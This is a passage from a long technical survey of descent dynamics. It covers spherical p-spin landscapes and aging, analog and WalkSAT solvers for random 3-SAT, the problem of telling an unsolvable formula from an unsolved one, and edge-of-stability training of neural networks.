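The lower edge of the semicircle reaches zero at the *threshold*, which is −2√((p − 1)/p), or −1.633 for p = 3. Almost all critical points above the threshold are saddles with many downhill directions, and almost all those below it are minima. Auffinger and colleagues proved that the chance of any minimum lying clearly above the threshold shrinks like e^(−cN²).

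The overall share of critical points that are minima is therefore about the same as the share at or below the threshold. On average this is e^(−N(p−2)/p), ignoring factors that change more slowly. For p = 3 and N = 1,000, it is about 10⁻¹⁴⁵, which is still about 10¹⁵⁶ times the coin-toss estimate of 10⁻³⁰¹. The landscape has around half a million minima.

The lowest critical points are arranged in layers. For p = 3, the deepest minimum is at about −1.657, and up to about −1.653 there are only minima. Above that, saddles with one downhill direction appear, then saddles with two, and so on up to the threshold. To get from the deepest minimum to another, a search has to cross a saddle, so H must rise by at least about 0.004N, a barrier that grows without limit as N increases.

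### Descent that never settles

The count suggests where a search might slow down, but it does not show that the search will get there. Cugliandolo and Kurchan, in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, worked out the descent itself in 1993. They studied steepest descent with random noise, whose strength physicists call the temperature. As N goes to infinity, the motion of all the coordinates reduces to equations for a few averages. The most important of these is the *two-time correlation*

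C(t, t′) = average of s_i(t) × s_i(t′) over all coordinates

This is the overlap between the search's positions at an earlier time t′ and a later time t. It is 1 if the search hasn't moved and 0 if the two positions are unrelated.

Cugliandolo and Kurchan found that at low temperature the height approaches a level set by the threshold. With vanishing noise, this is the threshold itself. The position, however, never settles. Over intervals much shorter than the time since the start, the noise makes the search jiggle, and the correlation drops to a value q. Over longer intervals, it keeps falling:

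C(t, t′) = q × (t′/t)^ν

Cugliandolo and Kurchan did not calculate the exponent ν, which is between 0 and 1. If ν = ½, for example, the correlation with the position at time 100 falls to half of q at time 400, but the correlation with the position at time 10,000 takes until time 40,000 to fall that far. The longer the search has run, the longer it takes to move a given distance. Physicists call this *aging*. A system in equilibrium doesn't age, because its correlations depend only on the time between two observations. The search therefore never reaches equilibrium.

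This result is compatible with Łojasiewicz's theorem because Cugliandolo and Kurchan let N go to infinity before time does. For any finite N, the objective is a polynomial on a sphere, so gradient flow without noise must converge to a single point. In a large but finite landscape, aging is a stage of the search that lasts longer as N increases.

The case p = 2 is simple enough to solve completely. Its only critical points are N pairs of opposite points, and just one pair are minima, both of them global. There are no false valleys at all. Yet Bonnaire and colleagues show that, in units where the lowest height is −1, gradient flow from a random start has height

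−1 + 3/(8t)

for large t. At t = 100, about one curvature in 7,000 is still negative, and the search moves mainly along directions that are almost flat. The lowest curvatures differ by only about N^(−2/3), so the search needs a time of roughly N^(2/3) to settle on one of the minima. For a million coordinates, this is about 10,000 units of time.

Thirty years passed before anyone proved that the height approaches the threshold when p is 3 or more. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (Sellke, 2023) showed that, with weak enough noise, the search comes as close to the threshold as desired in a time that doesn't depend on N. It then stays at most slightly above the threshold for a time that grows exponentially with N, but it can't get noticeably below the threshold in any fixed time.

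For this second half of the proof, Sellke used an earlier result about a broad class of methods whose output changes only slightly when the coefficients J change slightly. None of these methods can get below the threshold, and noisy descent behaves almost like one of them. The threshold is therefore an obstacle for other methods as well as steepest descent. The proof doesn't cover gradient flow without noise, because the proof's time limit becomes infinite as the noise vanishes.

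A search that stops at the threshold may still end close to the lowest height. For p = 3, the threshold is within 1.5% of the lowest height. For p = 10, the threshold is about −1.90 and the lowest height is about −2.14, so the search falls 11% short.

### Why high-dimensional valleys take so long to enter

Weak noise can't push a search over high barriers, and aging occurs even without noise. In *Phase space geometry and slow dynamics*, Kurchan and Laloux explain this aging by the shape of high-dimensional basins. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, 99.996% of the volume lies in the outer 1% of the radius. Basins of attraction are similar, so a random starting point is almost certainly very close to the border of its basin.

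A search that starts exactly on the border never leaves it, and usually ends at a saddle with one downhill direction. The border is divided into basins, one for each such saddle. These basins have borders too, where searches end at saddles with two downhill directions. Because the original border also has a huge number of dimensions, the random start is also close to one of these borders of borders, and the same argument applies many more times.

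Saddles with many downhill directions therefore almost trap the search. As it slowly moves away from their borders, fewer downhill directions remain, but there are always some as long as N is infinite. Most of the other directions curve steeply upwards and hold the search in a narrow channel whose floor is nearly level. Kurchan and Laloux remark that in high dimensions a ridge can also act as a channel. A later review, *Out of equilibrium dynamics in spin-glasses and other glassy systems*, concludes that high-dimensional wells "take long to fall into".

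This explanation agrees with the exact solution for p = 2, where the two basins are the halves of the sphere on either side of a plane. The sphere has radius √N, but a random start lies only about one unit from that plane. For larger p, nobody can map the borders between basins directly, so Kurchan and Laloux infer the same picture from the distribution of curvatures.

### Mixed models and the effect of the start

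Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, found that the 1993 picture is wrong for a model that mixes p = 3 and p = 4. In that picture, descent always approaches the same threshold, and its position eventually does not depend on where it started. For many years, physicists had expected the picture to hold for a wide class of models.

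Folena and colleagues prepared the starting point by letting a noisy search reach equilibrium at a chosen temperature. They then switched off the noise and followed the descent by solving the equations numerically. In the pure model with p = 3, the descent led to the threshold from every start prepared above the freezing temperature, where the noisy search can still reach equilibrium. In the mixed model, starts only slightly above freezing led below the threshold, and the search stayed correlated with its start. They estimated from an approximate solution that this happens for preparation temperatures up to about 13% above freezing.

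The pure model behaves differently because the height of a minimum determines its distribution of curvatures, so minima whose lowest curvature is zero exist only at the threshold. In a mixed model, such *marginal* minima exist over a range of heights, and the starting point influences which of them the search approaches. Careful preparation can therefore help, as in simulated annealing, which reduces the noise gradually. In the pure model, preparation helps only if it goes below the freezing point, which takes too long when N is large.

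It has been harder to settle whether a completely random start also has a lasting influence. The simulations in *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (2023) suggest that it does in some mixed models, if a running time of 1,500 is long enough to reveal the final behaviour. Aging slows the dynamics as time passes, so a correlation that seems to have stopped falling may still be falling very slowly.

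*Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics* (2025) describes the earlier runs as too short to decide the matter and introduces a method with adaptive time steps that reaches much later times. *Strong ergodicity breaking in dynamical mean-field equations for mixed p-spin glasses* (2025) solves the equations in a new way and reports "solid evidence" that the correlation never vanishes. This favours a lasting influence but does not prove it.

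### Jamming

*Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite dimensions* (Manacorda and Zamponi, 2022) studies a solvable model of soft spheres that repel each other when they overlap. The objective is zero when no spheres overlap, which is possible only at low density. At low density, gradient descent removes every overlap and converges exponentially fast to one of many possible arrangements. At high density, the spheres jam and overlaps remain. The objective then approaches a positive value as a power law in time, and the search ages.

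The same division appears when a simple classifier has to fit random labels. Some setting of the weights gets every label right only if there are few enough examples. Manacorda and Zamponi treat this limit on the classifier's capacity as the counterpart of jamming.

It is still unclear how the jammed search behaves at late times. In simulations with a finite number of spatial dimensions, the spheres eventually stop moving away from their starting positions, which suggests that the start has a lasting influence. But the distance at which they stop seems to grow with the number of dimensions, so this influence may vanish in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Manacorda and Zamponi also compared the existing methods for calculating the final value of the objective and found that none gives the right answer in the jammed phase.

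### A hidden solution

In all these landscapes, one deep valley is as good as another, but in many practical problems the data contain a particular answer. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, studied a model of this kind, the *spiked matrix-tensor model*. The answer is a hidden vector, called the signal. The data are the products of every pair and every group of p of its coordinates, all with random noise added. The search tries to recover the vector by minimising the mismatch with these noisy products.

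Let Δ₂ be the variance of the noise in the pairs, and Δ_p the variance of the noise in the groups of p. The groups make the landscape rough, while the pairs supply a pull towards the signal. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that gradient flow from a random start reaches the signal if

Δ₂ < [−Δ_p + √(Δ_p² + 4(p − 1)Δ_p)] / [2(p − 1)]

For p = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, the right-hand side is (−1 + 3)/4 = ½, so 1/Δ₂ has to be greater than 2. Three cases show how this compares with the presence of bad minima, which are minima unrelated to the signal:

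| 1/Δ₂ | Exponentially many bad minima? | Outcome of gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | yes | stays unrelated to the signal |
| 2.3 | yes | finds the signal |
| 2.7 | no | finds the signal |

To see how the search can succeed in the middle case, consider the curvatures at a bad minimum. Without the pull of the signal they form a semicircle. The pull adds a downward bend in the signal's direction, with a relative strength of

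θ = (1/Δ₂) / √((p − 1)/Δ_p + 1/Δ₂)

If θ is at most 1, the bend produces no curvature outside the semicircle. If θ exceeds 1, one curvature falls below the semicircle's lower edge, and its direction points partly towards the signal. At threshold minima that edge is at zero, so this curvature is negative as soon as it separates, and the minima become saddles. Setting θ = 1 gives the condition above.

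Deeper bad minima curve upward strongly enough in every direction to remain minima. But a search from a random start doesn't enter their basins. It descends to the threshold, where the former minima now have a downhill direction, and follows that direction to the signal. The chance of success therefore depends on whether the minima that attract a typical search are stable, and much less on how many bad minima there are.

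This escape requires the pairs. Bonnaire and colleagues note that if the data contain only products of three coordinates, the signal does not affect the critical points that have zero overlap with it. A band of bad minima then survives at any finite signal strength.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived the condition with physicists' methods, and it matches earlier numerical estimates, but they say that mathematically it is a conjecture. The limit is specific to gradient flow and is not inherent to the problem. The best known algorithm, approximate message passing, succeeds whenever Δ₂ is below 1, which is twice the limit for gradient flow in the example.

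Even when gradient flow succeeds, it may appear stuck for a while. If only the pairs are available, the problem can be solved exactly. Bonnaire and colleagues write ρ for the strength of the signal, which becomes detectable when ρ exceeds 1. The search first approaches a height of −1, as it would without a signal, and leaves after a time of about log N/(ρ + 1/ρ − 2). For ρ = 2 and a million coordinates, it leaves after about 28 units of time and then converges exponentially to the global minimum at −1.25.

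### Neural networks described by similar equations

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) applied these methods to a neural network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. The network learns from examples labelled by another network of the same kind, the teacher. The widths of both networks grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and the number of examples grows as the square of the number of inputs.

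They found that, with a penalty on large weights, gradient flow converges to the global minimum of the penalised objective if the network is wider than a critical width, and ends at a higher value if it is narrower. The critical width is smaller than the number of inputs, so a network can be narrower than its input and still escape bad solutions. Adding units is a different remedy from strengthening the signal, because the extra units change the landscape and open new directions of descent.

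The derivation replaces the network's inputs with a simpler random model and assumes that the search settles down at late times. Simulations support both steps, but Martin and colleagues leave a rigorous treatment for later. Their equations also contain large matrices, whereas those of the p-spin model reduce to a few averages.

Martin and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Montanari and Urbani used equations of this type to show that learning and overfitting (fitting accidental details of the training examples) occur on separate timescales. In such a model, a search can find a useful solution long before the model's weights stop changing.

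### Real objectives

Real objectives have structure that these models lack. The p-spin landscape is statistically the same in every region, while a neural network's objective depends on its data and architecture. A network's perfect fits often form continuous surfaces, as Rebjock and Boumal describe, whereas the critical points of a p-spin landscape with p ≥ 3 are typically isolated. There is no reason to expect the same threshold formula or the e^(−N/3) share of minima to hold for a real network.

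Half of Sellke's proof applies to any smooth landscape on a high-dimensional sphere, random or not, whose derivatives are suitably bounded. It shows that descent with weak noise quickly gets at least as low as the highest approximate local minimum. An approximate local minimum is a point where the gradient is very small and nearly all the curvatures are positive or close to zero. The time the search needs to get past saddles with a substantial share of downhill directions therefore doesn't grow with N. How good the solution is depends on how high the approximate minima lie, which nobody knows for most real objectives.

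Folena and colleagues warn against generalising from the pure p-spin model, whose special symmetries, they write, misled physicists for two decades into expecting a simple link between the landscape and the descent. Adding a single term with a different p breaks that link. Researchers who compare the training of real networks with aging in glasses therefore have to measure the networks themselves.

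## Simulations of solvers facing many, few or no solutions

A random landscape always has a lowest point, but many practical problems have a fixed standard that no candidate may be able to meet. The best-studied example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Researchers can change a single ratio to generate SAT problems with many, few or no solutions, and watch how a solver behaves.

A SAT problem has N variables, each either true (1) or false (0), and M *clauses*. A clause such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" holds if at least one of its parts is true, and a solution makes every clause hold. In 3-SAT, each clause contains three different variables, so it rules out exactly one of the eight ways to set them. Sumi, Varga and colleagues (2016), in *Order-to-chaos transition in the hardness of random Boolean satisfiability problems*, give an example with three variables and four clauses:

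| Clause | Setting it rules out |
|---|---|
| not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | 110 |
| x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | 010 |
| not x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | 100 |
| not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ | 111 |

The solutions are 000, 001, 011 and 101. A search can move between all four by changing one variable at a time, because 001 differs from each of the others in only one variable. Adding the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" rules out 001. Any two of the remaining solutions differ in two variables, so this one clause has split a connected group into three isolated points. Three more clauses can rule those out, leaving the problem with no solution. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) uses the same eight-cornered cube to show how larger problems break up.

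### Random 3-SAT

Researchers generate a random problem, or *formula*, by picking three variables at random for each clause and ruling out one of their eight settings, also chosen at random. When N is large, the ratio of clauses to variables, α = M/N, largely determines what the solutions look like. A *cluster* is a set of solutions connected by changing one variable at a time, and a variable is *frozen* in a cluster if it has the same value in every solution there.

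| α | Typical solutions |
|---|---|
| below 3.86 | almost all in one large cluster |
| 3.86 to about 4.25 | exponentially many separate clusters |
| about 4.25 to 4.267 | only clusters with many frozen variables |
| above 4.267 | none |

The third regime is so narrow that it is hard to measure. In *Exhaustive enumeration unveils clustering and freezing in random 3-SAT*, Ardelius and Zdeborová (2008) started with every possible clause on up to 100 variables and removed clauses at random until a solution appeared, then until an unfrozen solution appeared. After 20,000 repetitions, they estimated the freezing point at 4.254 ± 0.009. They expect it to lie below the satisfiability threshold of 4.267, but the gap is of borderline statistical significance.

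The average number of solutions is 2^N × (7/8)^M, since a random setting satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. For N = 200, this is about 10²⁵ at α = 3 and 10¹¹ at α = 4.25. The average stays above 1 until α = 5.19, even though almost all formulas have no solution above α = 4.267, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions dominate the average.

### A solver with growing weights

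Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2011), in *Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction*, turned SAT into a continuous search:

1. Each variable becomes a number sᵢ between −1 (false) and 1 (true). The candidates fill an N-dimensional cube, with the true-or-false settings at its corners.
2. Each clause m gets a measure of violation Kₘ between 0 and 1. For "x₁ or x₃ or not x₉", it is (1 − s₁)(1 − s₃)(1 + s₉)/8, which is zero if any part of the clause is fully true.
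3. The objective is V = Σ aₘKₘ², where each aₘ is a positive weight that usually starts at 1.
4. The position follows gradient flow on V. Meanwhile, each weight grows at the rate aₘKₘ, so it increases exponentially while its clause remains violated.

If the weights were fixed, this would be gradient flow on an analytic objective, and by Łojasiewicz's theorem it would settle at a single point, possibly a false minimum. *Dynamical system-based computational models for solving combinatorial optimization on hypergraphs* (Bashar, Mallick and colleagues, 2022) describes a related solver with fixed weights, which could also settle at a false minimum.

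A small example shows how growing weights remove a trap. The clause "x₁ or x₂" appears once, and "x₁ or not x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂" appear eight times each. The only solution is to make both variables true. With fixed weights, a search that starts with both variables at −0.5 settles with both near −0.74, because the repeated clauses counter the single clause's pull toward the solution. At that point, K is 0.76 for the single clause and 0.11 for each of the others, so the single clause's weight grows much faster. The trap exists only while each group of eight outweighs the single clause by more than 4 to 1. Once the ratio falls below that, the slope leads all the way to the solution.

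Łojasiewicz's theorem no longer applies because the weights keep changing the landscape. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai proved that the position still cannot repeat a cycle exactly, because the weights of the violated clauses would grow with each lap and change the forces. They also argue that the search must leave every region that contains no solution, but they support this only with a sketch of a proof and simulations.

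### From smooth paths to chaos

Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai ran the solver on formulas with 200 variables, starting five searches from points very close together. At α = 3 the five paths stayed together and ran smoothly to a solution. At α = 4.25 they soon separated and wandered erratically. All five still reached solutions, so this is *transient chaos*, which lasts only until the search gets near a solution.

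To map the basins of attraction, they took a formula with 50 variables, varied the starting values of two of them over a 400 × 400 grid, and coloured each starting point by the solution it led to. Smooth curves separated the colours when the formula had few clauses, but the boundaries became fractal as they added more. In a related problem, where exactly one variable in each clause must be true, they found boundary points that touch three basins. Near such a point, a rounding error can send a simulated search to a different solution.

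They then measured how long the search takes at α = 4.25, using 100,000 formulas for most sizes between 20 and 150 variables. The fraction still unsolved fell exponentially with time. The time needed to solve a given share of formulas grew as N^1.66, where N is the number of variables, so doubling N roughly tripled the time. This range of sizes is narrow for establishing a power law, and even if the law holds for every N, it does not provide a fast computer algorithm.

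The time in this law is the variable t in the equations. A computer has to follow the path in small steps, and it needs an enormous number of steps for hard formulas because their paths turn so sharply. The fraction unsolved after n steps falls only as a power of n, and the exponent shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. Doubling N therefore more than squares the number of steps needed, raising it from 10,000 to about 300 million. An electronic circuit that obeyed the equations directly would avoid the steps, but Sumi and colleagues point out that its voltages or currents would have to grow exponentially.

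*Efficient solution of Boolean satisfiability problems with digital memcomputing* attributes this burden to the chaos and presents a rival continuous solver that keeps its weights within fixed limits. *Accurate modeling of continuous-time SAT solvers in SPICE* (2024) lists the absence of chaos among the rival solver's reported properties.

### The escape rate as a measure of hardness

Formulas with the same N and α can differ greatly in difficulty, so Sumi and colleagues measured each formula separately. They started thousands of searches from random points and fitted the fraction still running at time t to e^(−κt). The number κ is the *escape rate*, and 1/κ is roughly the average search time. Their measure of hardness is

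hardness = −log κ / log N

With 100 variables, a search takes on average about 10 units of time at a hardness of 0.5, and about 1,600 at a hardness of 1.6, which is near the highest value expected.

A hardness of 0.5 marks the onset of chaos. The cube's longest diagonal has length 2√N, so the time for a search that heads directly to a solution should grow no faster than √N. In random 3-SAT, the average hardness crosses 0.5 at α ≈ 3.28. This matches simulations with 1,000 variables, in which the basin boundaries were still smooth at α = 3.25 but fractal at 3.30.

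Sumi and colleagues trace the chaos to clusters that have just lost their solutions. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are frozen at true in some cluster, and we add the clause "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃". Every former solution in the cluster now violates exactly one clause. This raises the valley's floor but keeps its shape, so it still attracts the search and holds it until the weights have grown enough. In one formula with 16 variables, long searches appeared just when added clauses cut the number of clusters from seven to two.

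Chaos can occur in problems that some methods solve easily. It begins at a ratio of 3.28, far below the ratios where the best solvers start to fail. It also occurs in XORSAT, where each clause fixes whether the number of its true variables is odd or even. Yet ordinary elimination of variables solves XORSAT quickly.

### WalkSAT

Most local searches for SAT stay at the corners of the cube and change one variable at a time. WalkSAT, a popular one, starts from a random setting and repeats three steps, as Seitz, Alava and Orponen, in *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability*, describe:

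1. Pick a violated clause at random.
2. If changing one of its variables would break no clause that currently holds, change that variable.
3. Otherwise, with probability p, change a random variable in the clause. With probability 1 − p, change the one that breaks the fewest clauses.

The noise level p strongly affects the range of α over which the number of changes grows in proportion to N. On formulas with 100,000 variables, Seitz and colleagues found that this range extended to α ≈ 4.1 with p = 0.45, but ended before 3.9 with p = 0.65. The best setting, p = 0.57, extended it to slightly beyond 4.2. These formulas are hundreds of times larger than those in the 2011 scaling test of the continuous solver, though that test used a harder ratio.

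This result refuted a common conjecture that local search must slow down once the solutions split into clusters. In *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems*, Zdeborová (2008) suggests that frozen variables cause the difficulty instead. Evidence from 3-SAT offers some support. The best algorithm of 2008, a message-passing method called survey propagation, worked up to about 4.252, almost exactly the estimated freezing point. But Sumi and colleagues mention a later version that solves some formulas beyond that point, so freezing is not an absolute barrier.

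A pure random walk, which always changes a random variable in the chosen clause, fails at a much lower α. *Relaxation and Metastability in the RandomWalkSAT search procedure* shows two runs with 500 variables. At α = 2 the number of violated clauses falls to zero. At α = 3 it falls to a plateau and fluctuates there, and the time to escape grows exponentially with the number of variables. Formulas with 500 variables at α = 3 still have about 10⁶³ solutions on average, so a plateau in the number of violated clauses is poor evidence that a formula has no solutions.

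### When the formula has no solution

The continuous solver has no way to signal that a formula has no solution. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai ran it on unsatisfiable formulas with 200 variables at α = 4.5, and the variables kept fluctuating. Sumi and colleagues state that on such formulas the search runs forever and is permanently chaotic. The simulations support this for formulas not far above the threshold, but nobody has proved it in general. The proof that exact cycles are impossible covers unsatisfiable formulas, but it doesn't establish chaos, because a path can avoid repeating itself without being chaotic.

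With many more clauses, the search can settle at a point that isn't a solution. Molnár, Molnár and colleagues (2018), in *A continuous-time MaxSAT solver with high analog performance*, ran the original equations on a formula with 10 variables and 80 clauses, and the position quickly converged to the centre of the cube, where every variable is halfway between true and false. This contradicts the 2011 supplement's argument that only a solution can hold the search permanently.

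The centre can do so because every clause is equally violated there, so all the weights grow at the same rate and can stay in balance. In 3-SAT, each K is ⅛ at the centre, so each clause contributes 1/64 of its weight to V. At a corner, a violated clause contributes its full weight. With equal weights, V is therefore lower at the centre than at every corner if the best corner violates more than 1 clause in 64, as in the formula with 80 clauses, where the best corner violates 3.

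Molnár and colleagues looked for the corner that violates the fewest clauses, a task called MaxSAT. They added a term to V that is highest at the centre and zero at the corners. With this term, the search on the same formula reached the best corner by time 10, left it, and returned at around times 16, 22 and 41. Unlike an aging search in a random landscape, it finds the best answer early but repeatedly leaves it.

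This solver therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop. Molnár and colleagues run many short searches and measure the rate at which the searches reach each number of violated clauses. The rate is lower for smaller numbers, and extrapolating to a rate of zero gives an estimate of the minimum. On a competition problem with 250 variables and 1,000 clauses, the estimate settled on 5 after 7,000 runs, and run 189,562 found a setting that violates 5 clauses.

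The estimate can be wrong. An earlier version of the work, *A high-performance analog Max-SAT solver and its application to Ramsey numbers* (Molnár, Varga and colleagues, 2018), reports a problem for which the rule predicted a minimum of 0, meaning that a solution existed, when the correct minimum was 2.

### Telling "none exists" from "not yet"

A formula with 200 variables and exactly one solution becomes unsolvable if we add a long clause that rules out only that setting of the variables. A search that uses only information about which clauses fail at the settings it examines will behave identically on both formulas until it examines that one setting out of about 10⁶⁰. If it has found nothing so far, it cannot determine whether a solution exists. AI agents given unsolvable tasks face the same difficulty.

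A long search without success is some evidence that no solution exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how long a successful search would take. Suppose that a formula is equally likely to have a solution or not, and that the time to find an existing solution averages 100 units and is exponentially distributed, as in the simulations. After 500 units without success, the probability that a solution exists is only 0.7%. If the average were 10,000 units, the probability would still be 49%. Nobody knows the average in advance, and Sumi and colleagues found that it varies widely even among random formulas of the same size and ratio.

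A proven time limit would solve much of this problem. *WalkSAT is linear on random 2-SAT* (2024) recounts Papadimitriou's 1991 proof for 2-SAT, where each clause has two variables. He showed that a random walk finds an existing solution in an expected time of order n² for n variables. If the expected time is at most T and a solution exists, a run of length 2T fails at most half the time, so the chance that twenty independent runs all fail is less than one in a million. For 3-SAT, all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, so a limit that covers every formula is too long to be useful.

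A *complete* solver can settle the question with certainty. It picks a variable, tries one value, follows the consequences, and backtracks to the other value if it meets a contradiction. Consider these four clauses:

- x₁ or x₂
- x₁ or not x₂
- not x₁ or x₂
- not x₁ or not x₂

If x₁ is true, the last two clauses require x₂ to be both true and false. If x₁ is false, the first two clauses require the same. These are the only cases, so the record of the search is a proof that no solution exists.

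Such a proof may take far too long to find. On the competition problem with 250 variables, the best complete solver of 2016 found a setting that violates 5 clauses but could not prove within the 30-minute limit that 5 was the minimum. Molnár and colleagues ran another complete solver for more than five weeks, and the best setting it found violated 9 clauses.

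## Experiments on neural networks whose weights never settle

Researchers can map the solutions of a small SAT formula, but a neural network has too many weights for that. They can still record its weights, gradient and objective (called the *loss* in this field) throughout training. They first used such records to help test an old fear that training would end in a poor local minimum. Later, they used them to show that the weights of many networks do not come to rest.

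### The fear of bad local minima

The fear was strong enough to shape practice. It motivated techniques such as unsupervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled data before it starts on the real task. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) tested whether minima really stand in the way. The method takes a network's starting weights θ₀ and final weights θ₁, and computes the loss at points on the straight line between them:

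θ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁, with a running from 0 to 1

The test covered seven kinds of network, and in most of them the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. The smallest network of this type multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, and has to output 1 for an input of 1. Its loss is (uv − 1)², which equals (1 − a²)² at the point (a, a) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The loss is flat at the start of the line, because the origin is a saddle, and then falls to zero.

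There were exceptions. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, had a low, wide barrier near its starting point. For one generative model, the line ran through a local minimum with a high loss, but the training path went around it. A barrier also separated two solutions that one network reached from different random starts, so separate minima do exist.

A smooth line is fairly weak evidence about the whole landscape, because it is one direction out of millions and training does not follow it. All seven networks also performed well on competitive benchmarks, so probably none of them had got stuck.

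Two other papers from the same period drew attention away from local minima. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) recount that in 2014 Dauphin and colleagues blamed saddles for slow training, and that in 2015 Choromanska and colleagues compared networks to the spherical p-spin model. If networks behaved like that model, they would stop at the threshold, in one of the highest and widest minima, though that minimum might still be good enough.

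### Trained networks and glasses

Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested the comparison by measuring networks the way physicists measure glasses. They trained four networks, from a small convolutional one with about 60,000 weights to much larger ones, and usually kept training them long after they got every training example right. They computed the average squared change in the weights between step t_w and step t_w + t. In an aging system, this change depends on t_w as well as t.

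Training went through three phases. At first the loss hardly changed. Then it fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the networks aged like a glass. Once the loss was close to zero, the aging stopped and the weights diffused, like a particle pushed around by random collisions. The p-spin model lacks this last phase and keeps aging.

The slowdown in the second phase probably comes from nearly flat directions rather than barriers, since it also occurred in a very wide network of a type that supposedly has no barriers. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut that network's hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, its loss levelled off well above zero and its weights showed dynamics much like those of a glass. They conjectured that bad minima play a part only in networks below a certain size, with a sharp transition at that size. Martin and colleagues later calculated a critical width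 of this kind for a simpler network.

So the old fear was reasonable for small networks. For large networks, the measurements are less tidy than the three phases suggest. To compare different times, Baity-Jesi and colleagues had to divide by the strength of the gradient noise, which changes during training, and this correction worked less well for deeper networks.

The noise comes from *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Weights also fail to settle without this noise, so it cannot be the only cause of their movement.

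### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues removed the noise by computing every gradient from all the training examples. At each stage they measured the *sharpness*, the largest curvature at the current weights. On a parabola, gradient descent diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size.

The main experiment used 5,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost all of training but stayed below the limit of 600, and the loss fell smoothly. With η = 0.01, the limit was 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction, and each jump was larger than the last, as on a parabola. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked.

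On a parabola, the search would have diverged. Here the loss soon began falling again, unevenly from step to step but steadily over longer periods, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the *edge of stability*. They also trained a network with η = 2/200 and switched to η = 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. The larger step size had therefore been holding it down.

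The same thing happened in eleven small network designs, in a Transformer (the design behind most language models) and in three standard image networks. Adding momentum changes only the limit, which is 3.8/η in one common version that keeps 90% of the previous speed.

Smaller steps could in principle avoid all this, but training would take many more of them. When Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow on VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay within the limit throughout, the step size would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. It took 329 steps with η = 0.16, for which the sharpness limit is only 12.5.

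Classical theory guarantees that the loss falls at every step if η is below 2/L. The theorem still holds, but at practical step sizes its condition fails for most of training. Cohen and colleagues tested the classical advice to reset η to 1/sharpness at every step. This lowered the loss every time, but it did clearly worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises. It rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. With the most common loss for classification, it drops again near the end of training. With SGD, it doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower.

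### How oscillation lowers the curvature

A network with two weights, u and v, shows why the search doesn't diverge. In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) consider the loss (u × tanh v)², where tanh v is close to v when v is small. Every point with v = 0 is a perfect solution, and these points form a valley along the u axis. The curvature across the valley is 2u², so the valley gets narrower as u grows.

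The search starts at u = 13 and v = 0.01 with η = 2/150. The curvature there is 338, more than twice the limit of 150, so v flips sign and grows with each step, from 0.01 to −0.035, 0.12 and then −0.42. The slope in the u direction is 2u × tanh² v, which always pushes u towards zero, and pushes harder as the swings in v get wider. As u shrinks, the valley widens and its curvature falls. The search moves along the valley until the curvature is about 150, at u ≈ 8.7, and converges there.

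Ahn and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from almost every starting point cannot converge to a point whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. The step size η therefore rules out some perfect solutions but not others. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses another simple function on which the search oscillates and then converges to a point whose sharpness is just below this limit.

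In a real network, ordinary descent keeps pushing the sharpness up while the oscillation pushes it down. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, reduce this contest to two equations. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then

new x = −(1 + ηy) × x

new y = y + η × (α − βx²/2)

The number α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how steeply the sharpness varies from place to place. The first equation is the usual step on a parabola, since 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy). The term βx²/2 arises because the curvature changes, whereas on a parabola it is constant.

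The two equations produce a loop:

1. While x is tiny, y rises steadily.
2. Once y is positive, x flips sign at every step and grows exponentially.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When y becomes negative, x shrinks again, and the loop starts over.

For α = β = 1 and small steps, if x starts at 0.01 and y at 0, the size of x rises to about 5 and falls back to 0.01 in each loop, while y swings between about −3 and 3. Damian and colleagues note that the equations have the same form as the classic model of predators and prey, whose populations also rise and fall without end. Their analysis assumes that only one curvature is near the limit, but in the networks that Cohen and colleagues examined, several of the largest curvatures reached it.

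### The central flow

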